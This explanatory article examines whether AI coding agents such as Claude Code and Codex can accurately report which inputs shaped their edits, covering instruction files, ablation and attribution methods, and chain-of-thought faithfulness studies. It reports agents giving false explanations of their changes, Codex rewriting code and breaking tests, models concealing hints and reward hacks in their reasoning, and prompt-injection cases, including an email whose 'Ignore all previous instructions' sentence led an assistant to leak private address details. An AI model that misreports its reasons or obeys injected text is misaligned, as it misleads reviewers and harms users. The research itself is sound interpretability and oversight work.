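# Can AI coding agents report which inputs shaped their decisions?

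## What does a coding agent read, and what would an accurate report of it say?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a language model that carries out software tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. A developer types a request, such as "add a progress message to the import script", and the agent finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and writes a closing message about what it did.

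Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* points out that the request is only a small part of the text the model works from. The rest includes instructions from the agent's maker, standing guidance kept in the project, source code, command output and the agent's own earlier text. When a developer asks why the agent made a change, the agent may credit any of these. The accuracy of its answer depends on what the model had received when it made the change, and on how much the answer claims. Few experiments directly ask coding agents why they made a change. Most of the research examines related subjects, such as the reasoning that models write before an answer or their reports of finished work.

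### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so to open or edit a file or run a command, it writes a structured request called a tool call. The harness, the software around the model, checks the request against the user's permissions, passes it to the operating system and adds the output to what the model reads next. In an example from UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, the model requests `pytest -q`, the tests run, and the line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" goes into the model's input.

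*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness builds an input and sends it to the model, which returns either a tool call or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the input, and sends the whole list again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then. Codex keeps each request to the model independent of the last, so it sends the full history every time, and each new input normally starts with an exact copy of the previous one.

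The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. Because the context grows at every step, any question about causes has to refer to a particular step. A file the agent opened after writing a line cannot have shaped that line, even though both appear in the same session.

### What loads before the request

By the time the model sees the developer's first message in Codex, Bolin's account has the following already in place, in this order:

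1. a system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls;
2. definitions of the tools the model can call;
3. base instructions for the particular model, which come with Codex unless the user substitutes a file;
4. a message describing the sandbox, including which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission;
5. optionally, further developer instructions from the user's configuration;
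6. the contents of any instruction files;
7. the working directory and the user's shell.

Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The instruction files, the note about the working directory and the typed request all have the role "user", so only the wording around the text distinguishes a sentence the user typed a minute ago from one a colleague committed to a file last year.

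Claude Code starts in a similar way. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt takes about 4,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and is marked "You never see it." Milco, a user who wrote *Proceed Without Asking*, found a section of it only by searching the program file. According to another copy of Anthropic's page, Claude Code is also given the working directory, the operating system, the git branch and recent commits, and the names of available tools. It also loads "auto memory", which is notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions.

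Coding agents also read instruction files, where developers keep standing guidance for them. Codex reads files named AGENTS.md. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's glossary, since version 2.1.277 it has also read AGENTS.md in repositories that have no CLAUDE.md, though not in every session. GitHub's Copilot agent accepts both names (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). The presence of a file in a repository therefore doesn't prove that a given agent received it.

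The text in the context also doesn't always match the file on disk. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex takes one global file, then at most one file per directory from the project root down to the working directory, and stops adding files when their total size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default. Claude Code loads files from the working directory and above at launch, and loads those in subdirectories only when the agent reads something there. Anthropic's documentation adds that the harness strips block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md before the model receives it, but the agent sees them if it later opens the file with its reading tool.

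### The wording around instruction files

Claude Code and Codex CLI both put instruction files in a user message, with added text that *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces. Claude Code tells the model that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly. Codex CLI gives no such order. It heads the message "AGENTS.md instructions for", followed by the project path, and puts the file's contents inside INSTRUCTIONS tags.

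Other evidence about Claude Code's wording points the opposite way. HumanLayer's *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a software vendor's blog post, describes how to intercept the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers, and reproduces a reminder that "this context may or may not be relevant to your tasks". *Getting Claude to Actually Read Your CLAUDE.md* (Dex, 2026) reported the same phrase in March 2026. This reminder and the strict order to follow the file could appear at opposite ends of the same message, or they could belong to different versions of the program. If a model receives both, it is ordered to follow the file and also permitted to disregard it, so knowing how the file is delivered is not enough to predict what the model will do with a particular line.

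Accounts differ on how Codex presents instruction files to the model. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* describes a separate message for each file, headed with the file's directory. Xu and Wu, who tested a later version, describe a single message containing both the user's personal file and the project's. This could matter for self-reports because separate headings show the model where each rule came from, while a rule from the personal file may have no label of its own in a combined message under the project's path.

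### What instruction files contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest description of these files and covers 2,303 of them from 1,925 public repositories. Most of the content is practical. The paper classifies the instructions into 16 types. Implementation details appear in 69.9% of files, architecture in 67.7%, and commands for building and running the project in 62.3%. Security and performance each appear in 14.5%.

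The files are fairly long and hard to read. The median length is 485 words for CLAUDE.md, 535 for Copilot's files and 335.5 for AGENTS.md. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where a score below 30 counts as very difficult, the median CLAUDE.md scores 16.6 and the median AGENTS.md 39.6. A typical file therefore holds many separate rules, and an agent that reports only "I followed AGENTS.md" doesn't identify which of them shaped a particular line of code.

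Many of the rules are also descriptions. Xu and Wu give the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is phrased as a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote the rule. When the code changes, the rule still reads as a command but no longer describes the code accurately. Old lines tend to stay in these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers maintain them in short bursts, mostly by adding lines and seldom by deleting them. In a different sample, a survey of 441 company repositories cited by Xu and Wu, 73.8% of such files never changed after the first commit.

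Well-run projects also have outdated guidance files. Xu and Wu found that after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a guidance file still listed version 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's own repository included an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

### What arrives during the work

Once the agent starts, most new text comes from tools. The model receives source code as the output of a file-reading command, in the same form as test results, error messages and web pages. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a hostile sentence in a web page cannot redirect the agent. Xu and Wu point out that a model can therefore receive the same project convention twice, with more authority as an instruction in AGENTS.md than as tool output when the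 agent opens the code.

A coding agent also reads some text that nobody requested. In Claude Code, a rule can apply only to certain file paths, and the harness inserts it when the agent reads a matching file. Add-ons can attach text to what the user types. According to the release notes that Anthropic (2026) publishes for Claude Code, text that a "mod" (one type of add-on) attaches to a prompt has stayed in the user's turn since November 4, 2026, instead of being sent as a system message. Five days later, the harness began to show the model only the start and end of long commands in notices about background work. Such details change from week to week, so an account of what an agent read must specify the version that was running.

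A coding agent also reads messages from other agents. Claude Code can hand a side task to a subagent, a second instance with its own context. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, only the subagent's final message and some metadata come back, so if the subagent read forty files, the main agent has read only a summary of them. Since August 2026, separate Claude Code sessions have also been able to message each other, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026).

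When a long session approaches the context limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses a structured summary, then re-reads up to five of the files the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. It also reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, so if somebody has edited that file since the session began, the agent continues under different instructions. Rules tied to particular paths are lost, except for what the summary mentions, until the agent next touches a matching file. Codex originally used a written summary too. According to Bolin, it now receives a list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation but that developers cannot read.

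### An invented example

Suppose a repository once printed its progress messages, but every module now calls `logger.info()` instead. Its AGENTS.md still says "Use print() for progress messages." A developer asks a coding agent to add a progress message to the import script. The agent opens two neighbouring modules, both of which use the logger, and then writes `print("Import finished")`. When the developer asks why it used `print()`, the agent replies, "I matched the surrounding code."

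This case is invented, but it resembles the projects Xu and Wu built for an experiment in which agents mostly followed the outdated file. The reply sounds like a sensible engineering reason, but anyone who opens the neighbouring modules can see that it is wrong. It can be read as any of three claims, and how wrong it is and what the right answer would be depend on the reading.

### Exposure, agreement and influence

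The weakest claim a report can make about an input is exposure, meaning that the text was in the context when the agent acted. In the example, the reply correctly implies that the agent had seen the surrounding code, but it leaves out AGENTS.md, which the agent had also received. Evidence for exposure comes from a record of what the harness sent, and the model's opinion adds nothing to it. Claude Code's `/context` command shows which instruction files loaded. OpenAI's instructions for AGENTS.md offer two checks. Users can ask Codex to "List the instruction sources you loaded", which yields a self-report, or they can open the log file, which is stronger evidence because it is a record.

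A stronger claim is that the action agrees with the input. "I matched the surrounding code" is on its face such a claim, and it is false because the surrounding code uses the logger. A linter or a careful reviewer can check this by comparing the action with the input, without knowing anything about the model. But an action can agree with many sources at once. `print()` agrees with AGENTS.md, with thousands of Python tutorials and with the habits a model picks up from its training data, and an action can even agree with a file the agent never received.

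What the developer wanted to know was whether the input made a difference. Influence is the change in the probability of an action when an input is removed or altered. If *a* is the action, *c* the context and *c*₋ᵢ the same context without input *i*, the influence of *i* on *a* is

P(*a* | *c*) − P(*a* | *c*₋ᵢ).

In the invented case, suppose the agent writes `print()` in 90 of 100 runs with the outdated line and in 15 of 100 runs without it. The line's estimated influence is then 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. If the agent instead wrote `print()` in 88 of the 100 runs without the line, the line would have had almost no influence, even though the agent had read it and the code agreed with it. Someone with only the log and the finished code could not tell these two situations apart. They would need to run the agent again with the input changed, or intervene on the model in some other way.

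A file can also influence the main agent's actions indirectly. If a subagent reads AGENTS.md and reports "this project uses print()", the file may shape the new code without entering the main agent's context. A report that listed only what the main agent had read would be accurate about that but would omit the file the rule came from.

The example would have been harder if the neighbouring modules had also used `print()`. A reviewer could not then have faulted "I matched the surrounding code" by reading, but it might still have been false. The agent might have been following AGENTS.md, and would have written `print()` whatever the modules contained.

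An accurate report in the original case might be: "AGENTS.md has an instruction to use print(). The two modules I opened use a logger. I wrote print(), which matches AGENTS.md but not the modules. I have not tested whether I would have done the same without that instruction." This is longer than the agent's actual reply, and less satisfying because it leaves open whether the instruction influenced the edit. An agent that answers right after the edit has not rerun the task, so any firmer claim about influence would be a guess, even if a good one. But the report does disclose the conflict. Codex's recommended system prompt already includes a similar instruction, to follow the codebase's conventions and, "if you must diverge, state why".

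### Who needs an accurate answer

UT Austin's slides teach students to accept an agent's work only when the evidence matches the goal. For a code change, the obvious evidence is the diff and the test output, which show what changed and whether it works, but not why the agent chose `print()`. A test suite will probably pass with either convention. A reviewer who believes the agent's explanation has a reason not to open the neighbouring modules, and opening them is the only step that would expose the mistake.

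Someone debugging an instruction file needs to know which individual lines influenced the agent. The outdated sentence in AGENTS.md will load again in the next session and for every colleague who uses an agent on the project. If the agent attributes its edit to the surrounding code, the developer may correct that edit and leave the sentence in the file. If the agent instead names a line that had no influence, a developer who deletes it will waste time and still see the same behaviour.

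After an agent deletes data or sends a file to the wrong place, an incident investigator must first establish exactly what the agent read, in what order, and which version of each file it saw, as the repository may have changed since. The investigator must then find out whether the text that led to the action came from the user, the agent's maker, a colleague's instruction file, a web page or another agent, because responsibility and the remedy differ in each case. Rerunning the session may be unsafe, or impossible if the outside systems have changed. It is then tempting to rely on the agent's own explanation of what influenced it, when that explanation is hardest to check.

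## How can we tell which input changed an agent's action?

Checking an agent's explanation requires a measurement that doesn't rely on what the agent says. The most direct one is ablation, rerunning the agent with one input removed to see whether its action changes. Ablation estimates the input's influence, which is the probability of the action with the full context minus its probability without that input. Developers usually can't see these probabilities, so they have to estimate them by running the agent many times with and without the input and counting how often it takes the action.

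### A worked example

In the invented `print()` example, the outdated line in AGENTS.md had an influence of 0.75, based on 100 runs with the line and 100 without it. Suppose the developer can do only 20 runs of each kind, and restores the repository to its pre-edit state before each one. If the agent writes `print()` in 18 runs with the line and 3 without it, the estimate is again 0.75.

The standard error of this difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20), or about 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.95. The line clearly affected the action, but 20 runs in each condition are too few to measure the effect precisely. Weaker influences are much harder to detect. If an input raised the rate of an action from 40% to 50%, the same number of runs would typically give an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which includes zero. Narrowing that interval to ±0.10 would take about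 190 runs in each condition.

An input can also make an action less likely. The neighbouring modules use a logger, so the agent might write `print()` slightly more often if it never saw them. If it explained a `print()` call by saying "I matched the surrounding code", it would then be crediting an input that had made the call less likely.

Even a precise estimate describes what the agent tends to do, not what caused one particular edit. If the agent would have written `print()` in 3 of the 20 runs even without the line, then at least 15 of the 18 `print()` edits depended on it. The counts don't show whether the edit the developer asked about was one of them.

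### Scoring a list of named inputs

An agent may name several sources, and some may have mattered while others didn't. The two scores defined here are this reference's own, and they borrow their names from the evaluation of search engines. Let *N* be the set of inputs the agent names, and *I* the set of inputs whose influence on the action is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.10. Then

precision = |*N* ∩ *I*| / |*N*|

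recall = |*N* ∩ *I*| / |*I*|.

Precision is the share of the named inputs that were influential. Recall is the share of the influential inputs that the agent named. Suppose AGENTS.md and a subagent's message were both influential, and the agent names AGENTS.md and the neighbouring modules. Only AGENTS.md is a correct match, so precision and recall are both 0.5. An agent that said only "I matched the surrounding code" would score zero on both. An agent that listed all 30 inputs in its context would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 2/30, or about 0.07, and the list would be little help in fixing the problem.

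The scores also depend on how the developer defines the action. If the action is "adds a progress message", the developer's request has a large influence, because the agent would probably not add a message without it. If the action is "chooses `print()` over the logger when adding a message", the request may have no influence. To keep the scoring fair, the developer should choose the action, the candidate inputs and the threshold before reading the agent's answer.

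### Where ablation goes wrong

Removing one input at a time gives the wrong answer when two files contain the same rule. Suppose the developer's personal instruction file also asks for `print()`, and 20 runs in each condition give these invented results:

| Files containing the rule | Runs with `print()` |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md and the personal file | 18 of 20 |
| AGENTS.md only | 18 of 20 |
| The personal file only | 18 of 20 |
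| Neither | 3 of 20 |

Deleting just one copy changes nothing, so each copy has a measured influence of zero, and an agent that correctly names AGENTS.md gets a precision of zero. The developer sees the influence of 0.75 only after deleting both copies. Testing every combination would solve this, but ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs.

The opposite error occurs when two inputs have an effect only in combination. Suppose the agent obeys the line in AGENTS.md only because its system prompt includes an order to follow instruction files exactly. Removing either the line or the order then lowers the rate to 3 in 20. Each input gets an influence of 0.75, and the two add up to twice the actual effect.

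One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. It is the average of what an input contributes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. With the duplicate rules, the copy added first contributes 0.75 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.375. With the inputs that work only together, the one added last contributes 0.75, so each again averages 0.375. The credit now adds up correctly, but the scores are the same in both cases, even though the cases need different repairs. The developer must delete both duplicates but only one of the joint causes.

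An agent can also act differently when rerun with identical inputs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them always choose the most likely word. The causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the number of requests the server processes together. A different result in a single rerun is therefore weak evidence that a changed input caused it.

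Removing an input completely can be difficult too. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) saw GPT-5.1 mini run several commands to find instruction files, then read them more than once, even though the files were already in its context. If a developer removes a file from the opening messages but leaves it on disk, an agent like this may open it.

All of this takes more time and compute in long sessions. To test an edit that came after 200 tool calls, the developer must either repeat the whole session many times or reconstruct the agent's exact context just before the edit. If the harness has compacted the history, the text needed to reconstruct that context may be gone.

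### Replaying a run from a chosen step

Shah's open-source tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, starts partway through a recorded run to look for the step that caused a bad outcome. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent decided on the refund one step earlier.

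The tool needs the exact state before each step, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and the message history. It also needs a function from the developer that scores each outcome between 0 and 1. It restores the state at one step, makes a change and lets the agent continue many times, which gives a range of outcomes with confidence intervals. The change can be any of five kinds:

- drawing the agent's action again from the same state;
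- forcing a particular action;
- replacing a tool's result;
- editing the history;
- switching to another model from that step onward.

Replacing a tool's result or editing the history could test an input's influence, because either change amounts to ablation from a chosen point. Shah's method for locating the responsible step instead uses the simplest change, sampling the agent's action again. If the agent usually avoids the refund when it decides again, the bad outcome was not yet settled at that step.

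Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so looking up the order may seem to matter only because the agent gets another chance to make the refund decision. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome by an amount whose confidence interval excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In the refund case, it is the decision to refund.

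Shah checked the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one of them, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. Their sum was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The result is weaker evidence about coding sessions, because Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools rather than real ones with side effects. The test also covered two joint causes but no duplicate rules.

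After finding the step, a developer can see in the tool's report the context in which the agent made its decision. In the refund case, that context includes the planted instruction, which shows that the agent was exposed to it. To find out whether the instruction influenced the decision, the developer would have to remove it and replay the step.

### Scoring the text the agent had already read

Developers who can get the model's probabilities don't need to rerun the agent. They can instead calculate how likely the model was to produce the recorded action given different parts of the history. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages.

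They first divide the session into components, such as a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a piece of the agent's reasoning. They show the model the first component, then the first two, and so on, each time calculating the log probability of the action *a* that the agent eventually took. The score of component *i* is the gain when it arrives:

*g*ᵢ = log P(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ) − log P(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ₋₁).

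A component with a large gain made the action much more likely. Within that component, the method gives each sentence *s* two scores. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log probability when *s* is removed, which tests whether the sentence was necessary. "Hold" compares the action's log probability given *s* alone with its log probability given the whole history up to that point, which tests whether the sentence was sufficient. The method adds the two scores and ranks the sentences by the total.

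In the `print()` example, deleting the outdated line lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.15, which would give a Drop of ln(0.90/0.15), or about 1.8. If a second file repeated the rule, Drop would fall to around zero, but Hold could stay high because either copy might be enough alone. Unlike Hold, the component scores would be skewed by the repetition. The first copy would get most of the gain and the second would get little, because the action was already likely when the second appeared.

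Qian and colleagues built eight test sessions with the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a user asked an assistant to read an email, and the assistant obeyed an instruction in the email to send private address details to an outsider. The method ranked the email above every other component and, within the email, the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" highest. In another session, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

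The highest-ranked sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a simpler method that only removed sentences one at a time. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators had chosen it as a likely contributor to the action. Qian and colleagues did not use reruns to check which sentences had changed the action. The result therefore shows close agreement with human readers, who can also be convinced by a plausible source that had no influence.

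### Asking about one part of an action

One action can contain several decisions with different sources. When an airline's AI agent cancels a reservation, the company's policy may explain why it chose to cancel, while the reservation number came from the customer. A single ranking of "important" inputs mixes these together. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the task. Given the history, the action and a question such as "Which policy governed this action?", the system must find the step where the basis for that decision first appeared and the later steps that carried it forward.

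The method uses small open-weight models in place of the agent's own model, so it also works for agents whose models are available only through an API. It first generates an alternative action that lacks the part in question, such as one that doesn't commit to a particular reservation number. It prompts a small model to choose between the real action and the alternative, then swaps the labels and repeats the prompt to reduce any preference for option A or B. It calculates how sensitive this choice is to each word in the history, giving extra weight to words related to the question. It then ranks the steps by the sum of their word scores, adjusted for length.

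The full system uses three small models to rank the steps. If all three rank the same step first, the system chooses that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their top candidates. On 1,041 test questions, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that Liu and colleagues asked directly. The rankings also changed with the question. When the researchers substituted a valid question about another aspect of the same action in 40 sessions, the ranking score for the original source fell from 0.671 to 0.355. A score of 1 means that source always comes first.

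Liu and colleagues say they trace the visible history of an action, which is different from finding its cause inside the model. Another model drafted the reference answers and people checked them, but nobody removed inputs to see whether the action changed. In the `print()` case, the method might correctly find that the convention first appeared in AGENTS.md, even if the agent would have written `print()` without it. This is useful for finding the file to correct, but it doesn't measure how much that file influenced the agent.

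### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

An explanation that names a cause also predicts what will happen when the cause changes. "I matched the surrounding code" predicts that the agent will write something different if the neighbouring modules use another convention. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system, CHIVE, around this idea as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. It works in four steps:

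1. It runs a model on a set of prompts and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent carries out 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs afterwards.
4. An independent judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma made a mistake in a function for generating random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the function's parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming them should prevent the mistake. The researchers treat the measured effects of such edits as ground truth, but not the written explanations, because a model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

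Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test tools that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Access to any of three such tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other, so Opus 4.8 still had to guess the connection, as it did with the transcript alone.

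The researchers also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on types of test they hadn't been trained on. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. This suggests that it may be better to ask an agent "Would you still have used `print()` without this line?" than "Why did you use `print()`?", although most of the behaviours in CHIVE were much simpler than a long coding session.

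### Attributing a result to a single step

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to measure the effects of individual steps in coding sessions. The agents had to find the files relevant to a reported software issue, a task with checkable answers and no external side effects. The researchers estimated 190 step effects across 38 tasks, using 1,901 replayed continuations that took 12.7 hours.

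Only 5.3% of the effects were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Half of the measured segments did not vary between replays. The amount of variation depended mostly on the task, and little on the position of a step or the type of tool. The steps may still have had effects, but this amount of replay could not reliably detect them.

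Asking another language model to read the transcript and name the responsible step takes less compute. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on failed runs by groups of agents, and Shah gives the best accuracy at naming the exact step as about 14%. Liu and colleagues list results for GPT-4o, now an old model, that range from 13.5% to 16.6% on automatically generated cases, below the 19.1% for random guessing. On hand-crafted cases the results range from 3.5% to 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. Liu and colleagues' own method reached 23.8% and 15.5%, respectively. Newer models may judge transcripts better, but even the best of these methods was wrong most of the time.

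He and colleagues found one reason such judgements mislead. They gave a judge model the same instructions each time and varied only whether it was shown the steps after the one it was evaluating. In 59 of 70 sessions, the judge blamed a later step when shown those steps than when not, and the average shift was more than half the length of the session. Two other judge models shifted in the same direction on a smaller set of sessions.

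When the original judge had the full transcript, 90% of the steps it chose used or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps. He et al. conclude that the judge found relevant steps but did not show that they had caused the result. An agent explaining its work at the end of a session also has the later steps in its context, so it could make the same mistake. However, this experiment did not test agents judging themselves.

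### How much instruction files influence agents

Researchers can measure an instruction's effect more easily when they can repeat the same kind of choice across many projects. The stale-file experiment by Xu and Wu used 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules and a passing test suite. In every project, the code followed one convention and the instruction file asked for another. A feature request required the agent to make four or five choices between such conventions, without mentioning them. Each choice was one of 16 kinds, including how to report progress and how to store amounts of money.

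The researchers ran each project with and without one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file. The sentence tells the agent that "when a repository's documentation and its existing code disagree", it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out, in its final reply, every inconsistency it found between the two. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each completed every project twice with the sentence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

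Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the existing code and the outdated instruction file in 79 of its 80 final replies, but usually followed the file anyway. One reply listed modules whose existing style went "against CLAUDE.md", implying that the code was wrong rather than the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

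With the sentence, 91.4% of the choices followed the code. The sentence's influence on following the code, as defined above, was 0.914 − 0.042, or about 0.87 (95% interval: 0.84 to 0.91). Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and neither rewrote existing code. The share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

This directly measures the added sentence's influence. The evidence about the outdated file is less direct, because the experiment had no condition without that file. But the file specified `print()` in some projects and logging in others, while the code used the other convention. The agents' choices followed the file in both directions, which a general preference for either convention can't explain. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving the code priority and how much from asking the agent to look for conflicts, since one sentence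 did both. It also covers only small projects and single unattended runs.

Instruction files can change what agents do without making them more successful. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of coding agent and model on two sets of tasks with no instruction file, with a model-written file, and, where one existed, with a file written by the project's developers. Neither kind of file significantly changed the success rate. Model-written files raised the cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, partly because the agents ran more tests and read more files.

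Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. Part of that difference may come from the projects themselves, since a project whose file recommends `uv` is probably set up for it. Gloaguen and colleagues also compared the same tasks with and without the files, and found that agents used project-specific tools more often when a file was present.

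*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined commits that agents had made during ordinary development in 268 repositories. It used automated checks to test whether agents followed individual instructions, where this was possible, which covered 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4% of these in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none.

The split is less clear than it looks because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one. Also, in a manual review of 94 checks, only 71.3% correctly tested the intended instruction.

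Voria and colleagues measured whether the finished code agreed with each instruction, but they had no matching runs without the instruction, so the results can't show that it caused the agreement. An instruction the agent broke may also have had some influence. If an instruction raised the chance of an action in each commit from zero to 30%, an agent making three commits would still break it in all three about a third of the time.

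## Do models name the input that changed their answer?

Once researchers know that an input changed a model's answer, they can count how often the model mentions that input. Most of these experiments use quiz questions rather than code. They examine the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it names what produced the behaviour.

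### The hint experiment

The standard test plants an input whose effect is easy to see:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought.

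If a hint changes a model's answer on 200 questions and the model mentions the hint on 50 of them, its disclosure rate is 25%. This rate measures recall for one input that the researchers know influenced the answer. The test doesn't measure precision, because nobody checks whether the other reasons in the chain of thought had any influence.

Some switches also happen by chance. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how often the model switches to options other than the hinted one.

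The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to the forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the paper compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their reasoning. This shows that a question can affect a model's answer in ways other than through the reasoning the model writes down.

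Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the study *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic put six types of hint into questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hints it used 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. For hints that suggested wrongdoing, such as unauthorised access to the answer, the rates fell to 29% and 20%.

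Anthropic also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The rate at which models disclosed the input that changed their answer rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. When models learned to use reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the intended task, they disclosed the hack in fewer than 2% of cases.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations averaged 2,064 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,439 when they included it. The Decoder suggests that this is because models put effort into hiding the hints. Question difficulty could also account for some of the gap, since the models disclosed less on harder questions, which probably need longer reasoning.

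### The same hints on newer models

In the system cards it publishes with its models, Anthropic later wrote that newer Claude models hardly used such hints, which left the test with little to measure. A Redwood Research post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on …*, disputes this. It reports a rerun on thirty models, including several from 2026, with these six hints:

| Hint | What the model receives |
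|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user thinks the answer is X but wants to hear the model's view |
| Earlier answer | A previous turn in which the model appears to have answered X |
| Visual marker | Ten solved examples with a black square beside each marked answer, then a square beside X |
| Metadata | A block of data about the question that includes the answer X |
| Grader code | A checking function that accepts only X |
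| Unauthorised access | A message that the model has broken into the system and the answer is X |

Every model still followed some incorrect hints. The newer Claude models did so less than the older ones, but far more than one system card's "essentially not at all". The type of hint mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed incorrect grader code much more than any other incorrect hint, and was barely affected by the user's opinion. Coding agents often have tests and checking scripts in their context, so the grader hint is probably the closest of the six to their work.

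All thirty models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from how the test works. A model given a correct hint can also write a valid argument for the answer, so the judge can't tell whether the model needed the hint. When the judge counted any mention of the hint, the gap shrank to 21 points. A model may also solve a question on its second attempt without using the hint. Excluding questions the model sometimes got right without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. The correct-hint results are also noisy because they come only from questions the model first got wrong, which left 11 to 83 questions per model on GPQA.

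If coding agents have the same tendency, they will be least likely to credit an instruction when it leads to good code. A developer who used their explanations to trim AGENTS.md could delete some of its most useful lines.

Of the thirty models, the open-weight ones disclosed hints most often. GPT-5 disclosed them fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models seldom did, even though they followed incorrect hints more than most models. These comparisons are rough because the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which could omit a hint that the full text mentions.

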